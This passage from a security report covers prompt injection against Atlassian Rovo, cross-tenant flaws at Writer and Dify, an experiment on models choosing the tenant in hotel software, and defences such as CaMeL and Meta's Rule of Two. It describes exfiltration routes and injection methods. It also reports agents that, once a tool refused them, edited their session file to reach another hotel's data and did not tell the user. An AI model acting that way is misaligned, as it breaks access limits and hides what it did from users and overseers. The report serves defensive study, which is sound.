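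The findings do not contradict the promise of tenant isolation, although a later report of reachable Rovo sessions is more directly relevant to it. The findings do raise doubts about detection, because Varonis saw no warning or request for confirmation, and neither research team mentions any sign that Atlassian noticed its tests. Atlassian may have detected the tests without intervening, but the data would already have left by then.

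A customer who read only about isolation and permissions could easily have expected more protection than Atlassian had promised. In Atlassian Community's *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, from about April 2026, a volunteer answered no, arguing partly that Rovo treats malicious text in a file as data, not commands. David C pointed out that language models cannot reliably make that distinction. PromptArmor reported its file attack to Atlassian about six weeks after readers commented on the article.

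### A web-search setting that left another way out

Willison calls the conditions that made these attacks possible the "lethal trifecta": an assistant can read private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Varonis found all three in Rovo. Customers buy Rovo to search their private data, and many also want it to read messages and files from outside, so external communication is usually the easiest to give up.

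In the summer of 2026, an administrator who wanted to keep Rovo's agents internal would probably have turned off web search. A post on Atlassian Community had promised that agents would then "stay strictly internal". PromptArmor found that its attack still worked, because the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening web addresses. The Hacker News attributes this finding to PromptArmor alone, since nobody else had publicly reproduced it by 8 August. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells monitoring of AI products, but its explanation is specific enough for Atlassian or a customer to check.

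Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* now describes two switches, both on by default. "Web search" controls whether Rovo can search the web, and "Web access" controls whether it can use public web pages at all. Turning off web access also disables web search. The web access switch appears to be the control that was missing from PromptArmor's test. Atlassian does not say whether the switch blocks web addresses that the assistant composes itself, and it warns that connected tools may still work when web access is off.

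A narrower control might let Rovo keep browsing. PromptArmor traced the flaw to a tool that would open any address, including one that Rovo had just made up. The platform's code could instead open only addresses that exactly matched one the user had typed or a search had returned. Rovo could then open a news article but could not add the text of a ticket to the request. This check would work the same way whatever the model had read, like a row policy in PostgreSQL.

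The platform could also ask the employee to approve each request. This would help only if the employee saw and read the full address, which seems unlikely when the assistant may open dozens of pages for one research task.

Blocking one route by which data can leave Rovo may not be enough to prevent leaks. PromptArmor noticed that Rovo also displays images from web addresses in its answers, which can send data out when the images load, though it did not demonstrate a complete attack using this method. Varonis describes SearchLeak, an earlier attack on another assistant that had no direct internet access. In that attack, the data left through trusted services and the user's browser.

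Data can also leave through the product's ordinary functions. Willison describes a June 2025 demonstration against Atlassian's Model Context Protocol server, in which an outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee used an AI action on the ticket, the instructions ran with the employee's privileges and could copy internal data into the outsider's ticket. Larkdesk would face the same problem because its assistant drafts replies to the people who write in. Blocking web access would not stop a draft from including someone else's correspondence, so a receptionist would have to catch the error before sending the reply.

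### A central fix and a long wait

Atlassian fixed the link flaw by changing its own servers, and loacker confirmed that the fix worked. From 8 July, every tenant was protected without having to install anything or know about the flaw.

Customers who run Atlassian's software on their own servers do not have this advantage. The Hacker News' *Atlassian Data Center Flaw Draws Exploitation Attempts Within Two Hours* (2026) describes a critical flaw, unrelated to Rovo, that let outsiders read certain files without logging in. Atlassian patched its cloud products itself, but customers with their own servers had to install updates or block the dangerous requests. Two hours after a security company published technical details, someone began trying to use the flaw against researchers' decoy servers. The researchers had counted only 15 attempts when the article appeared, but expected many more.

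Tenants of a hosted product avoid that race, but they depend on the platform to start work on a fix. Atlassian took about eight months to fix the link flaw, six of them after it had accepted the report and paid the reward. During that time tenants could not repair Rovo themselves, and because the report was private, they had no particular reason to restrict it.

PromptArmor waited 74 days before publishing the file attack. Publication let customers decide whether to restrict Rovo, but it also showed potential attackers that the attack was possible. Cloud customers could use only the settings Atlassian provided, whereas a customer hosting the software itself might have changed it or blocked its outgoing traffic.

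A central fix can also leave tenants unaware that they were at risk. Security teams commonly track flaws by CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. The Hacker News found no CVE number for either Rovo flaw as of 8 August. A company that relied on CVE alerts would not have known to check whether an employee had clicked a malicious link before July.

### What an administrator could switch off

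Varonis warns that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo. Atlassian confirms that some parts, such as ordinary search, always stay on, but administrators can turn off the AI features, including Chat and Agents.

| Control | What it turns off | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Searches of the public web | The tool for opening web addresses, in PromptArmor's test |
| Web access | Use of public web pages | Connected tools |
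| Block on one app | Rovo's AI features in that app | Chat and AI search shared with other Jira products on the same site |
| Block on a user group (newer Enterprise settings) | Rovo's AI features for those employees | The same features for everyone else |
| Disconnection of an outside service | Rovo's access through that connector | Everything in Jira and Confluence |

Blocking Rovo in an app does not necessarily protect that app's data. Atlassian warns that if AI is active for any app on a site, Rovo can use data from every app on that site. If a company blocked Rovo in Confluence to protect its personnel files, employees with access to those files might still be able to reach them through Rovo in Jira.

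Controls on user groups reduce the number of people an attacker could target. Under the newer Enterprise settings, an administrator can turn Rovo off by default and then allow particular apps and groups. An employee can use Rovo only if both the app and their group are allowed. For example, a company could let its engineers use Rovo in Jira but leave out its personnel department. An attacker who sent a malicious link to a personnel officer would then have no assistant to instruct. Customers on cheaper plans can block Rovo only app by app.

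Varonis advises customers to disconnect services they don't use and keep legal, personnel, financial and security-incident records out of Rovo's reach. It also recommends turning off browsing agents and multi-step automation where nobody relies on them. These measures limit the data an attacker can steal, even if Atlassian never learns of the flaw being exploited. But they also remove much of the reason for buying Rovo, which is to search everything in one place.

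Logs are a weaker substitute. According to Pieterse, Atlassian records when someone creates, changes or deletes an agent, and what agents do through automation rules. An administrator could use these records to investigate an attack, but would first have to recognise it among many similar research tasks. Varonis suggests alerts for unusual agent activity and regular tests with harmless planted instructions. A customer could also use such a test to check whether the web-access switch blocks the route that PromptArmor found.

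In a statement to SecurityWeek, Atlassian advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. An engineering team could do this for the files it uploads, but a help desk cannot, because its staff spend the day reading messages from strangers.

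## Platform flaws that let one customer reach another at Writer, Dify and Atlassian

An attacker who hijacked Atlassian's Rovo through prompt injection could take only what the employee using it could read. In 2026, security researchers also reported flaws that let one customer reach another at Atlassian and at the AI platforms Writer and Dify. They traced these flaws to the software the platforms run around their models. The evidence for the Atlassian flaw is much thinner than for the others.

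### The shared components that AI products add

A help desk mostly stores messages and shows them to people. Adding an assistant requires more components, many of which handle customers' text in readable form.

A code sandbox is an isolated environment for running programs that the platform hasn't checked. If the courier's clerk asks which depot had the most wet parcels last year, Larkdesk's assistant can write a short program to count them. Some platforms also let customers add their own code to an automated workflow. The platform sends the code to the sandbox, often with the data it processes.

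File parsers turn PDFs and office documents into plain text that a model can search. They have to open whatever people upload, including files from strangers. In *DifyTap*, a report from the security company Zafran, Shani and Zaban (2026) found that Dify's parser used an outdated PDF component with a memory flaw that had been public for about 18 months. A malicious PDF could have triggered the flaw, though Shani and Zaban do not report trying this.

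Previews let people view a document or try an agent while still working on it. A preview may therefore display one customer's material inside a website where another customer is logged in.

Tracing records what happens during each request. A model's answers vary, so a developer needs the exact messages to find out why an answer went wrong. Traces therefore contain whole conversations, along with processing times and token counts. Dify sends them to an outside monitoring service that the customer chooses.

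Larkdesk could run a separate copy of each component for each tenant, but most copies would sit idle, and the clerk might have to wait while a new sandbox started. A shared pool is cheaper and faster, but one missing check can expose every tenant whose work passes through the pool.

Several components may also share one sandbox. Rubrik Zero Labs, a security research group, ran its own code in the Microsoft 365 Copilot sandbox and found a document parser, a network proxy and a program that passed code and files in and out.

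### The preview that received a visitor's login at Writer

Writer sells a generative AI platform to large companies. The security company Sand Security found that previews of Writer's agents could leak login sessions from one organisation to another, and named the flaw WriteOut. The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security* reported the finding on 7 July 2026, after Writer had fixed the flaw.

A website treats anyone who presents a session token, usually stored in a cookie, as the person who logged in. A site that shows one customer's agent to another must therefore keep the visitor's token out of the preview, but Writer's preview environment received the token.

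According to Sand Security, an outsider with no access could take over any organisation on Writer "with nothing more than a link", which someone in the organisation had to click. The attacker could then use that person's account to read private chats and documents, and to reach data on agents, private models and connected services. The account could also expose credentials for language models, which the attacker could resell, as Storm-2139 allegedly did with Azure keys. If the victim was an administrator, the attacker could take control of the organisation's account.

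Like WriteOut, RovoBlast began with a click, but it only let the attacker run instructions in the victim's chat, whereas WriteOut gave the attacker the victim's login. The token leaked through the preview, where a safety classifier would not have detected it.

### Missing checks in Dify's shared cloud

Dify is an open-source platform for building chatbots and automated workflows. A company can run its own copy or use Dify's cloud service, which many customers share. Shani and Zaban found four flaws, three of which could affect other tenants on the cloud service.

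| Component | What Dify failed to check | What an attacker could reach | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing settings | Whether the app belonged to the requester's tenant | Messages and answers in any app the attacker could open as a user | Anyone with a builder's account, which was open to all on the cloud service |
| Plugin service | Whether the requester had logged in, and where the request would end up | Mainly performance data, and other tenants' plugin icons | Anyone who could connect to Dify |
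| Document preview | Whether the requester was allowed to see the file | The first 3,000 characters of another tenant's document | Anyone with a builder's account and the file's identifier |
| Files attached to chat messages | Whether the file belonged to the sender | A file uploaded by another user of the same tenant | Any user of the tenant's app who had the file's identifier |

The tracing flaw was the most damaging. If the university had built its public chat window on Dify's cloud, a stranger could have set Dify to send a copy of every later conversation to the stranger's own monitoring account. The assistant would have kept answering students normally.

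The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers could read these conversations without authentication. Shani and Zaban say the same in their summary, but they specify in their technical write-up that the attacker needed an account for building apps. Anyone could sign up for one on the cloud service, but on a company's private copy, this requirement would have kept most outsiders out.

Dify's plugin service received the highest severity score, 9.4 out of 10, although it exposed the least. It runs add-ons for all tenants and separates the tenants by an identifier in the address of each internal request. It relies on another component to fill in the right identifier, but that component also copied some text from outside requests into the address without checking it. An outsider could therefore redirect the request to other parts of the service. Shani and Zaban could reach little of value there,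 but they warn that any function Dify later added to the service could become a serious vulnerability.

To exploit the preview flaw, an attacker needed a file's identifier. Identifiers are long and random, so the attacker could not realistically guess one and would have to get it from somewhere else, such as a victim's browser history or another flaw. The preview function required only the identifier, whereas Dify's usual links to chat files also carry a cryptographic signature and expire after five minutes by default.

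In the flaw involving chat attachments, Dify checked the tenant but not the user, so the damage stayed inside one organisation. This was the only one of the four flaws that used a language model. The attacker attached someone else's file to a message and asked the chatbot for its contents. That is an ordinary request, and a well-behaved model has no reason to refuse it.

#### How many customers the flaws exposed

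The figure in SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* describes the size of the platform and is a poor guide to how many tenants were at risk from one another. Shani and Zaban name Volvo, Maersk, Panasonic and Thermo Fisher as users, but they do not say which companies use the shared cloud or how many of the million apps run there. They also found tens of thousands of Dify installations on the open internet. In an installation that serves only one company, the flaws could let colleagues see each other's data but not another customer's, though such installations often hold very sensitive material.

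Companies that run their own copies of Dify also have to install the fixes. Shani and Zaban found that common security scanners may not recognise Dify inside the software packages it ships in, and so may not warn about its flaws. Zafran sells a product that addresses this problem, but the explanation is easy to follow. Dify's build process copies its code into the package without the labels that scanners look for.

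#### When Dify fixed them

The researchers reported their first finding on 14 December 2025, and Dify published version 1.14.2 about five months later, on 19 May 2026. The researchers don't say when Dify fixed its own cloud service, which is the date that matters for cross-tenant exposure.

Sources disagree about whether the plugin service flaw has been fixed. Shani and Zaban write that version 1.14.2 fixed all four flaws, while Tech Jacks Solutions counted only three fixes and considered the plugin flaw still open. Shani and Zaban also list a version 1.14.3 from June but don't say what it changed. The tracing and preview repairs are better documented. OSV's *CVE-2026-41947* and *CVE-2026-41949*, two entries in a public database of software flaws, link each repair to a specific change in Dify's code. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41950* lists the attachment flaw as affecting only versions before 1.14.0.

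### A sandbox that ran every tenant as the same user

Imperva, another security company, had already found a different way across Dify's tenant boundary. In January 2026, it reported two flaws to Dify, one in the sandbox that runs customers' Python code.

The sandbox wrote each program to a temporary folder before running it. Programs from different tenants used the same folder and ran under the same user identity, and any program in the sandbox could read the files. Imperva's test program collected new files as they appeared. On the shared cloud, this exposed code from other tenants whose workflows ran on the same machine.

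Dify had scrambled the files, but weakly. It generated a random 64-byte key for each program and repeated it every 64 bytes, so in a 6,400-byte program, each byte of the key would scramble 100 bytes of code. Python code is full of predictable words and punctuation, which let Imperva work out the original text without the key.

Version 0.2.13 of Dify's sandbox, released on 19 March, kept the scrambling unchanged but gave each run its own user identity and a file that only that identity can read. Dify included the repaired sandbox in its main product on 25 March. Imperva says Dify never answered its messages and made the repairs without announcing them, so customers running older copies might not have known they needed the update.

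Imperva's other finding, a flaw in Dify, resembles WriteOut. Dify stored uploaded files at a separate web address, but the main application's address could serve them too. If a user opened a malicious image at the main address, the browser would run any code inside it as part of Dify. One click could give an attacker the user's account, including stored keys for models and other services. From version 1.13.1, released on 17 March, Dify made browsers download such files instead of displaying them.

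A sandbox that separates users properly can still fail if the software enforcing the separation has a flaw. In August 2026, The Hacker News reported a critical flaw in isolated-vm, a free tool meant to keep JavaScript programs apart while they run side by side. The flaw let code inside the tool escape to the machine running it. Programmers had downloaded isolated-vm nearly a million times in the previous week. A platform that used it to separate tenants on one machine could have left them all exposed to one another until it installed the repaired version. Giving each tenant a separate machine would have kept such an escape from reaching the others.

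### The reported flaw in Atlassian Rovo

In a short Reddit post on 24 September 2026, a user called Story_Lost wrote that someone had found and accessed Rovo sessions belonging to other users and tenants, and had then run code in them. The user blamed "simple isolation misconfigurations" and linked to a write-up on Medium. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026), an entry in a threat-tracking service, reproduced the post the same day.

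If the message is accurate, the boundary was in the environment where Rovo runs its sessions. The message does not say which setting was faulty, how many tenants an attacker could reach, or what kind of account the attacker would need. It says that the finding "was rated Critical" but not who rated it.

The analysis in OffSeq's entry is machine-generated and adds no facts to the message, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also makes the claim sound firmer than it is. Story_Lost remarked that AI security seemed to be regressing to simple mistakes and asked what others thought, but the entry's technical summary includes this opinion in its description of the flaw. The entry also describes what "attackers" could do, although the message mentions no malicious use.

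The claim is plausible because a similarly basic mistake had exposed other tenants' code in Dify's sandbox. But it is still only one person's account, and OffSeq had no details of a fix when it last updated the entry on 25 September. Atlassian may have fixed the flaw before the message appeared, as it did with RovoBlast.

The report is still worth taking seriously because it describes a worse failure than the prompt injections did. In those attacks, *L*(*u*) was the most that an attacker could take from one user *u*. If an attacker can enter the sessions of every user in a group *S*, the limit becomes

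⋃<sub>*u* ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*u*)

or everything that the assistant can reach for any of them. With a session flaw like the one reported, an attacker might reach all 17,600 tickets in the earlier Larkdesk example without a click from anyone, as long as all three people were using the assistant.

Such a flaw would also contradict Atlassian's promise of tenant isolation. Atlassian Community lists certifications that Atlassian offers as reassurance, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. Auditors for these standards check whether suitable security controls exist and whether staff follow them, so they could easily miss one badly configured sandbox.

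### Where a jailbreak could be the first step

Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have fixed any of these flaws. Attackers could reach Dify's tracing settings, previews and plugin service through web requests that did not pass through a model. They could also reach the sandbox without a jailbreak, because Dify lets customers run their own Python. Sand Security describes WriteOut as involving a link and a click, which leaves no obvious role for a jailbreak.

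The Rovo report describes the only one of these attacks that may have required a jailbreak. Its author describes an environment directed by a language model and an attack that ended in code execution. It is unclear from the Reddit message whether Rovo would run code for anyone who asked or whether the attacker first had to get past a refusal.

In some products, the model is the only route to the sandbox. Suppose Larkdesk's assistant runs code to answer questions about tickets but refuses to explore the machine it is running on. If the sandbox had the same weakness as Dify's, that refusal would be all that kept the courier's clerk from the university's files. Suppose also that the model refuses 99 out of 100 such requests and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

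1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

which reaches about 95% after 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. Larkdesk might also notice 300 strange requests and suspend the clerk, so the refusals have some value as an alarm. But if each run had its own identity and files, a successful jailbreak would let the clerk explore only a sandbox containing the courier's own data.

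Internal services raise the same problem. Dify's plugin service trusted the tenant identifier in each request because it expected only Dify's own software to set it. If Larkdesk gave its assistant a tool that could send requests to a service like that, the service would trust the model's requests too. A jailbreak, or instructions hidden in a customer's complaint, might then make the model send the wrong tenant's identifier.

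## An experiment on letting a model choose the tenant

Many multi-tenant tools deliberately let the model supply the tenant's identifier, then check that the user is allowed to see that tenant's data. Baig and colleagues tested this design on hotel management software in which each hotel is a tenant. They trace the design's weakness to a much older problem.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

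In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write in its home directory, which held the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

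The compiler had its own permissions and the customer's, and no way to indicate to the operating system which it was using. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sets of permissions. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

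A language model makes a worse deputy than a compiler. Baig and colleagues call a deputy "stochastic" when it holds more authority than the current request needs, may choose differently given the same input, and receives instructions and data as one stream of text. A programmer could specify which permission the compiler should use, but a model might choose correctly in a thousand tests and still choose wrongly in the next one.

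Authority also passes through more steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant only to summarise invoices. One message contains a hidden request for a payment, and the assistant passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the user never asked for a payment.

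### A check that passes for the wrong request

Suppose a freelancer answers messages for two of Larkdesk's tenants, the dental chain and the courier, and is working through the dentists' messages. The assistant has a tool, `get_tickets(tenant, limit)`, and the model fills in both values. A complaint sent to the dentists contains hidden instructions to fetch the courier's tickets. The model calls the tool with "courier" as the tenant. Larkdesk's server confirms that the freelancer may read the courier's tickets and returns them.

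As in the Rovo attacks, the check confirmed that the freelancer was allowed to see the tickets, but not that the freelancer had asked for them. This gap rarely matters in ordinary software, where fixed code sets the tenant and an attacker would have to change that code or steal a login. When a model sets the tenant, anyone who can get text into the prompt can influence the choice.

If *E*(*p*) is the set of tenants that user *p* may see, a hijacked model can reach

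⋃<sub>*t* ∈ *E*(*p*)</sub> Rows(*t*)

or all the data of all those tenants. If the dentists have 600 tickets and the courier 2,000, the freelancer's assistant can reach 2,600, although the work in hand needs only the dentists' 600. The university's tickets are safe because the freelancer has no right to them. A receptionist who works only for the dentists is not exposed to this problem at all.

### What the models asked for

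Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials in which AI agents did hotel tasks for a user who had access to three hotels but was working in one. They counted a leak whenever a tool result contained another hotel's data, and identified leaks from the server's log instead of the agent's account.

The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the tools took a hotel identifier from the model and checked it correctly. In the second, the tools had no such input, and the server took the hotel from the session. The third was the same as the first but added a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data.

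The trials covered eight model configurations and two ways of connecting the agent to the tools, a command line and the Model Context Protocol. The researchers checked 27 combinations of settings and found that both connection methods enforced the same rules.

Apart from a few harmless control tasks, each trial tried to get another hotel's data in one of three ways. In the "plausible pretext", the user says they are preparing a comparison and asks for a second hotel's figures. Other trials used a message dressed up as a system directive, or instructions hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. With the hotel identifier as an input and no standing instruction, the leaks were as follows:

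| Model | Plausible pretext | Fake system directive | Hidden in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

Baig and colleagues report the pretext result with two denominators. The model requested the other hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials (63%), and the tool served all 26 requests. The tool had no reason to refuse, since the user was entitled to data from all three hotels. The 63% rate describes the models' behaviour and depends heavily on which models the researchers included, because all 15 refusals came from the GPT-5.6 models. With twice as many GPT-5.6 trials and the same behaviour, the rate would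 have been 26 out of 56, or 46%, and the tool would still have served every request.

The pretext is an odd test of a breach, because the user typed the request and had the right to see the answer, and many hotel managers would be annoyed if the software refused. Baig and colleagues reply that the tool cannot distinguish a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one. That is true, but it makes the 26 disclosures weak evidence of harm. The guest's note is much closer to the freelancer's case, since the user never asked for the data. It succeeded in 9 of 66 trials, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tool also served all 46 requests that the models made after a fake directive or a guest's note.

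With the standing instruction, there were no leaks in 33 pretext trials. But 15 of those trials used GPT-5.6 models, which had leaked nothing without the instruction either. The evidence that it helps comes from Claude Opus 5, which leaked in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of 18 with it. The researchers did not test the instruction on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, where it was most needed.

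### Agents that changed their own session

When the tools had no hotel input, they never accepted a request for another hotel, but 12 of the 56 pretext trials still ended in a leak. The test setup kept the name of the current hotel in an unprotected file, and some agents could run commands on the same machine. After the tool refused them, seven agents changed the hotel in that file and five created a new file, and none mentioned this to the user.

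Eleven of the twelve forgeries were by Gemini 3.1 Pro and one was by GPT-5.4 mini. Command access made the forgery possible, but not every model attempted it: Claude Opus 5 leaked nothing in 15 trials with access and 15 without. The researchers' first detector checked for a changed file location, so it caught five cases and missed the seven in which the agent edited the file in place.

### The remedy line by line

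The forgeries show why removing the input is only part of the remedy. For the freelancer, a complete version would have three parts:

1. **Remove the tenant from the tool's inputs.** `get_tickets(tenant, limit)` becomes `get_tickets(limit)`. A hijacked model can still call the tool, but it has no way to name the courier.
2. **Bind the scope to a verified credential.** When the freelancer opens the dentists' inbox, the login service issues a signed token that names the dental chain. Larkdesk's server verifies the signature and ignores any other claim about identity in the request. An agent that edits the token invalidates the signature, and it doesn't have the key to make a new one.
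3. **Enforce the scope below the model.** The database, or code directly in front of it, adds the condition "tenant = dental chain" to every query, whatever the tool or the model requested.

With all three in place, the hidden instructions can reach at most the dentists' 600 tickets.

The production system that Baig and colleagues describe is less strict than the experiment, in which each session named one hotel. The production token lists every hotel the user may see, and the filter admits all of them. On Larkdesk, this would keep the freelancer's assistant out of the university's tickets but not out of the courier's. To get the protection the experiment measured, a platform has to issue a token for one tenant at a time.

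The filter must also cover every table a query uses. In the hotel database, bookings pointed to a shared register of guests, and one hotel's booking could refer to a record that another hotel had created. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows crossed between tenants this way, and the crossing records the researchers inspected all contained a name and a telephone number. A query that filtered only the bookings would have disclosed these records without any attack.

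A platform can enforce the condition in two places. In the stronger version, the application's database account can read only filtered views, so a query to an underlying table fails. PostgreSQL's row policies have a similar effect, but the hotel system uses MySQL, which doesn't have them. In the weaker version, one module in the application adds the filter, and any code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's data. The production system uses the weaker version because changing its database required approval. The researchers had tried the stronger version only on a local copy.

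### Slow queries for users with several tenants

Preventing the model from controlling the list of tenants can make queries much slower. For a user with one tenant, the database looks up that tenant in an index and finds the matching rows directly. For a user with several, an obvious approach is to store the list in the session and use a function to test whether each row's tenant is on it. The database then has to go through the whole index, because it can't look up a value hidden inside a function.

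With three tenants, such a query took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. Baig and colleagues rewrote it using MySQL's `JSON_TABLE` to turn the list into a small temporary table and join that to the data. This let the database look up each tenant in the index, and the median fell to 101 milliseconds, 57 times faster. The rewrite worked on about four-fifths of the tables they checked. The rest had no index on the tenant, so every version of the query was slow.

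The production system's module writes the list of tenants directly into each query and adds some other conditions, so the 57-fold figure does not describe it. Its queries took about 450 milliseconds for three tenants. Between 10 and 15 tenants, the database switched to a different index, and the time jumped from about one second to ten. The stronger version took about 1.5 seconds for 20 tenants, so the safer design was also faster here. A token for one tenant at a time would avoid the problem of lists.

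### How far the results apply

Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, the Saudi company that operates the hotel system. The team measured only one database, so the proportion of crossing records and the point at which queries slow down could be very different elsewhere. To check that the live system confines real users, they followed only one. They showed that the system rejects forged tokens but did not test whether it accepts a valid one.

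The central argument depends less on these measurements, because a tool with no tenant input cannot receive a tenant from the model, whichever database is used. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) independently proposes a similar design. It treats the model and everything the model writes as untrusted, enforces policy outside the model, and lists crossing a tenant boundary as one of the attacker's goals.

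The remedy does not protect data that the credential legitimately covers. The freelancer's hijacked assistant could still read all 600 of the dentists' tickets, send them to a stranger and issue refunds.

### Limiting a hijacked assistant within its own tenant

Detecting the hidden instructions does not reliably prevent this. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each defence, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time (summarised in Willison, *New prompt injection papers*, 2025). Two proposals from 2025, CaMeL and Meta's Agents Rule of Two, instead restrict what hidden instructions can do when they get through.

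#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL on Willison's idea of splitting an assistant into two models. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to summarise a complaint and send the summary to the practice manager. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. Here, the program would fetch the complaint, have it summarised and send the result. A quarantined model reads the complaint and writes the summary, but cannot call tools. If the complaint demands a refund, no refund is issued, because the program has no refund step and the complaint can't add one.

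The complaint might still corrupt a value that the program uses, such as an email address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

This design should stop the attack through the guest's note, since the note cannot change the program. It would not stop the attack that used a plausible pretext, because the user made that request.

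Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces usefulness vary widely. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites the original result on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% with no defence. *AgentSys* (2026) reports only 30% for CaMeL with GPT-4o mini, a small older model. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) measured 70% for the same model with no defence and 61% with their own design, which keeps raw private data away from the model.

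The policy checks explain some of the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with the checks off and 37.5% with them on, but both figures are rough because there were so few tasks. With the checks on, it resisted every attack in the runs that finished. Their own system completed 75% with its checks always on, partly because its program can mark certain outside data as trusted in advance.

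Committing to a program before seeing any data can also reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policy checks on industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred when a task turned out halfway through to need a step the program didn't include. The drop in completion may therefore shrink as models get better at planning. CaMeL also requires more computing, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task.

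CaMeL suits assistants that call well-defined tools better than those that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to the second kind and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the program, but could choose which of the planned steps the assistant took by misleading it about what was on the screen. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the assistant to a malicious site.

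Later work also found gaps in CaMeL's guarantees. Garby and colleagues showed that its labels can miss a secret that a program reveals by skipping a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when one assistant delegates to another. The first may copy text from a database into its instructions to the second, which treats that text as coming from its user. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when each assistant ran CaMeL separately. Passing the data through a separate channel reduced the success rate to zero.

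#### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline that a developer can apply without new software. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

This resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers actions that send no data out, such as refunds. Larkdesk's assistant has all three properties, because it reads strangers' messages, searches private tickets and can issue refunds. Under the rule, an employee would have to approve each refund and each outgoing reply. The dental chain's receptionists may check drafts anyway, so the rule would change little for them. The public chat window has no employee to approve actions, so the assistant there would have to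 give up either access to private tickets or the ability to act on them.

Meta does not report how much the rule reduces usefulness. The burden falls mainly on the people who approve actions, and Meta acknowledges that they may confirm a warning without reading it. It also expects the rule to work poorly for agents that run in the background, because stopping for approval disrupts them.

Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but soon qualified this in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram had labeled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things "safe", but Willison pointed out that it can do harm even without private data. For example, a Larkdesk assistant that could issue refunds but not see tickets could still give away the dentists' money.

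The rule can also fail when agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which one agent reads email from strangers, another reads private records and a third makes payments. Each agent can satisfy the rule on its own, but if the first two pass text to the third, the team has all three properties. The paper proposes tracing where untrusted text and private data can flow, and flagging any agent that can receive both and can also act. It repairs an example team by reducing incoming messages to a few parsed fields, so that no model reads the rest of the message.

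## Shared caches, saved conversations and gateways in model-serving software

A tool that identifies the tenant from a verified login can stop the courier's assistant from accessing the university's tickets. But the server that runs the model still processes both tenants' text, and it stores some of the results after answering. Researchers have measured several leaks caused by this, in model servers and in the gateways in front of them. These leaks don't require a jailbreak, because the attacker can exploit them without making the model break a rule.

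### How one server handles many tenants

A graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when it processes many requests at once. A model server therefore queues incoming requests and groups them into batches, so a courier's question and a dentist's may pass through the model at the same time.

The model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, a phase called prefill. It then produces the rest one token at a time. During prefill, the model calculates two sets of numbers for each token, known as keys and values, which it uses to produce every later token. The server stores them in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them at every step.

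This cache takes up roughly one megabyte of memory per token, according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), so a 2,000-token prompt would need about two gigabytes. Servers save memory and time by sharing it. The keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with the same words, the server can calculate that part once and use it for both. Reuse stops at the first difference. Reuse is very worthwhile for Larkdesk because all its prompts begin with the same platform instructions.

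Two widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, can share cached text between users automatically. They keep it until they run out of room, then discard what nobody has used recently.

### What a fast reply can reveal

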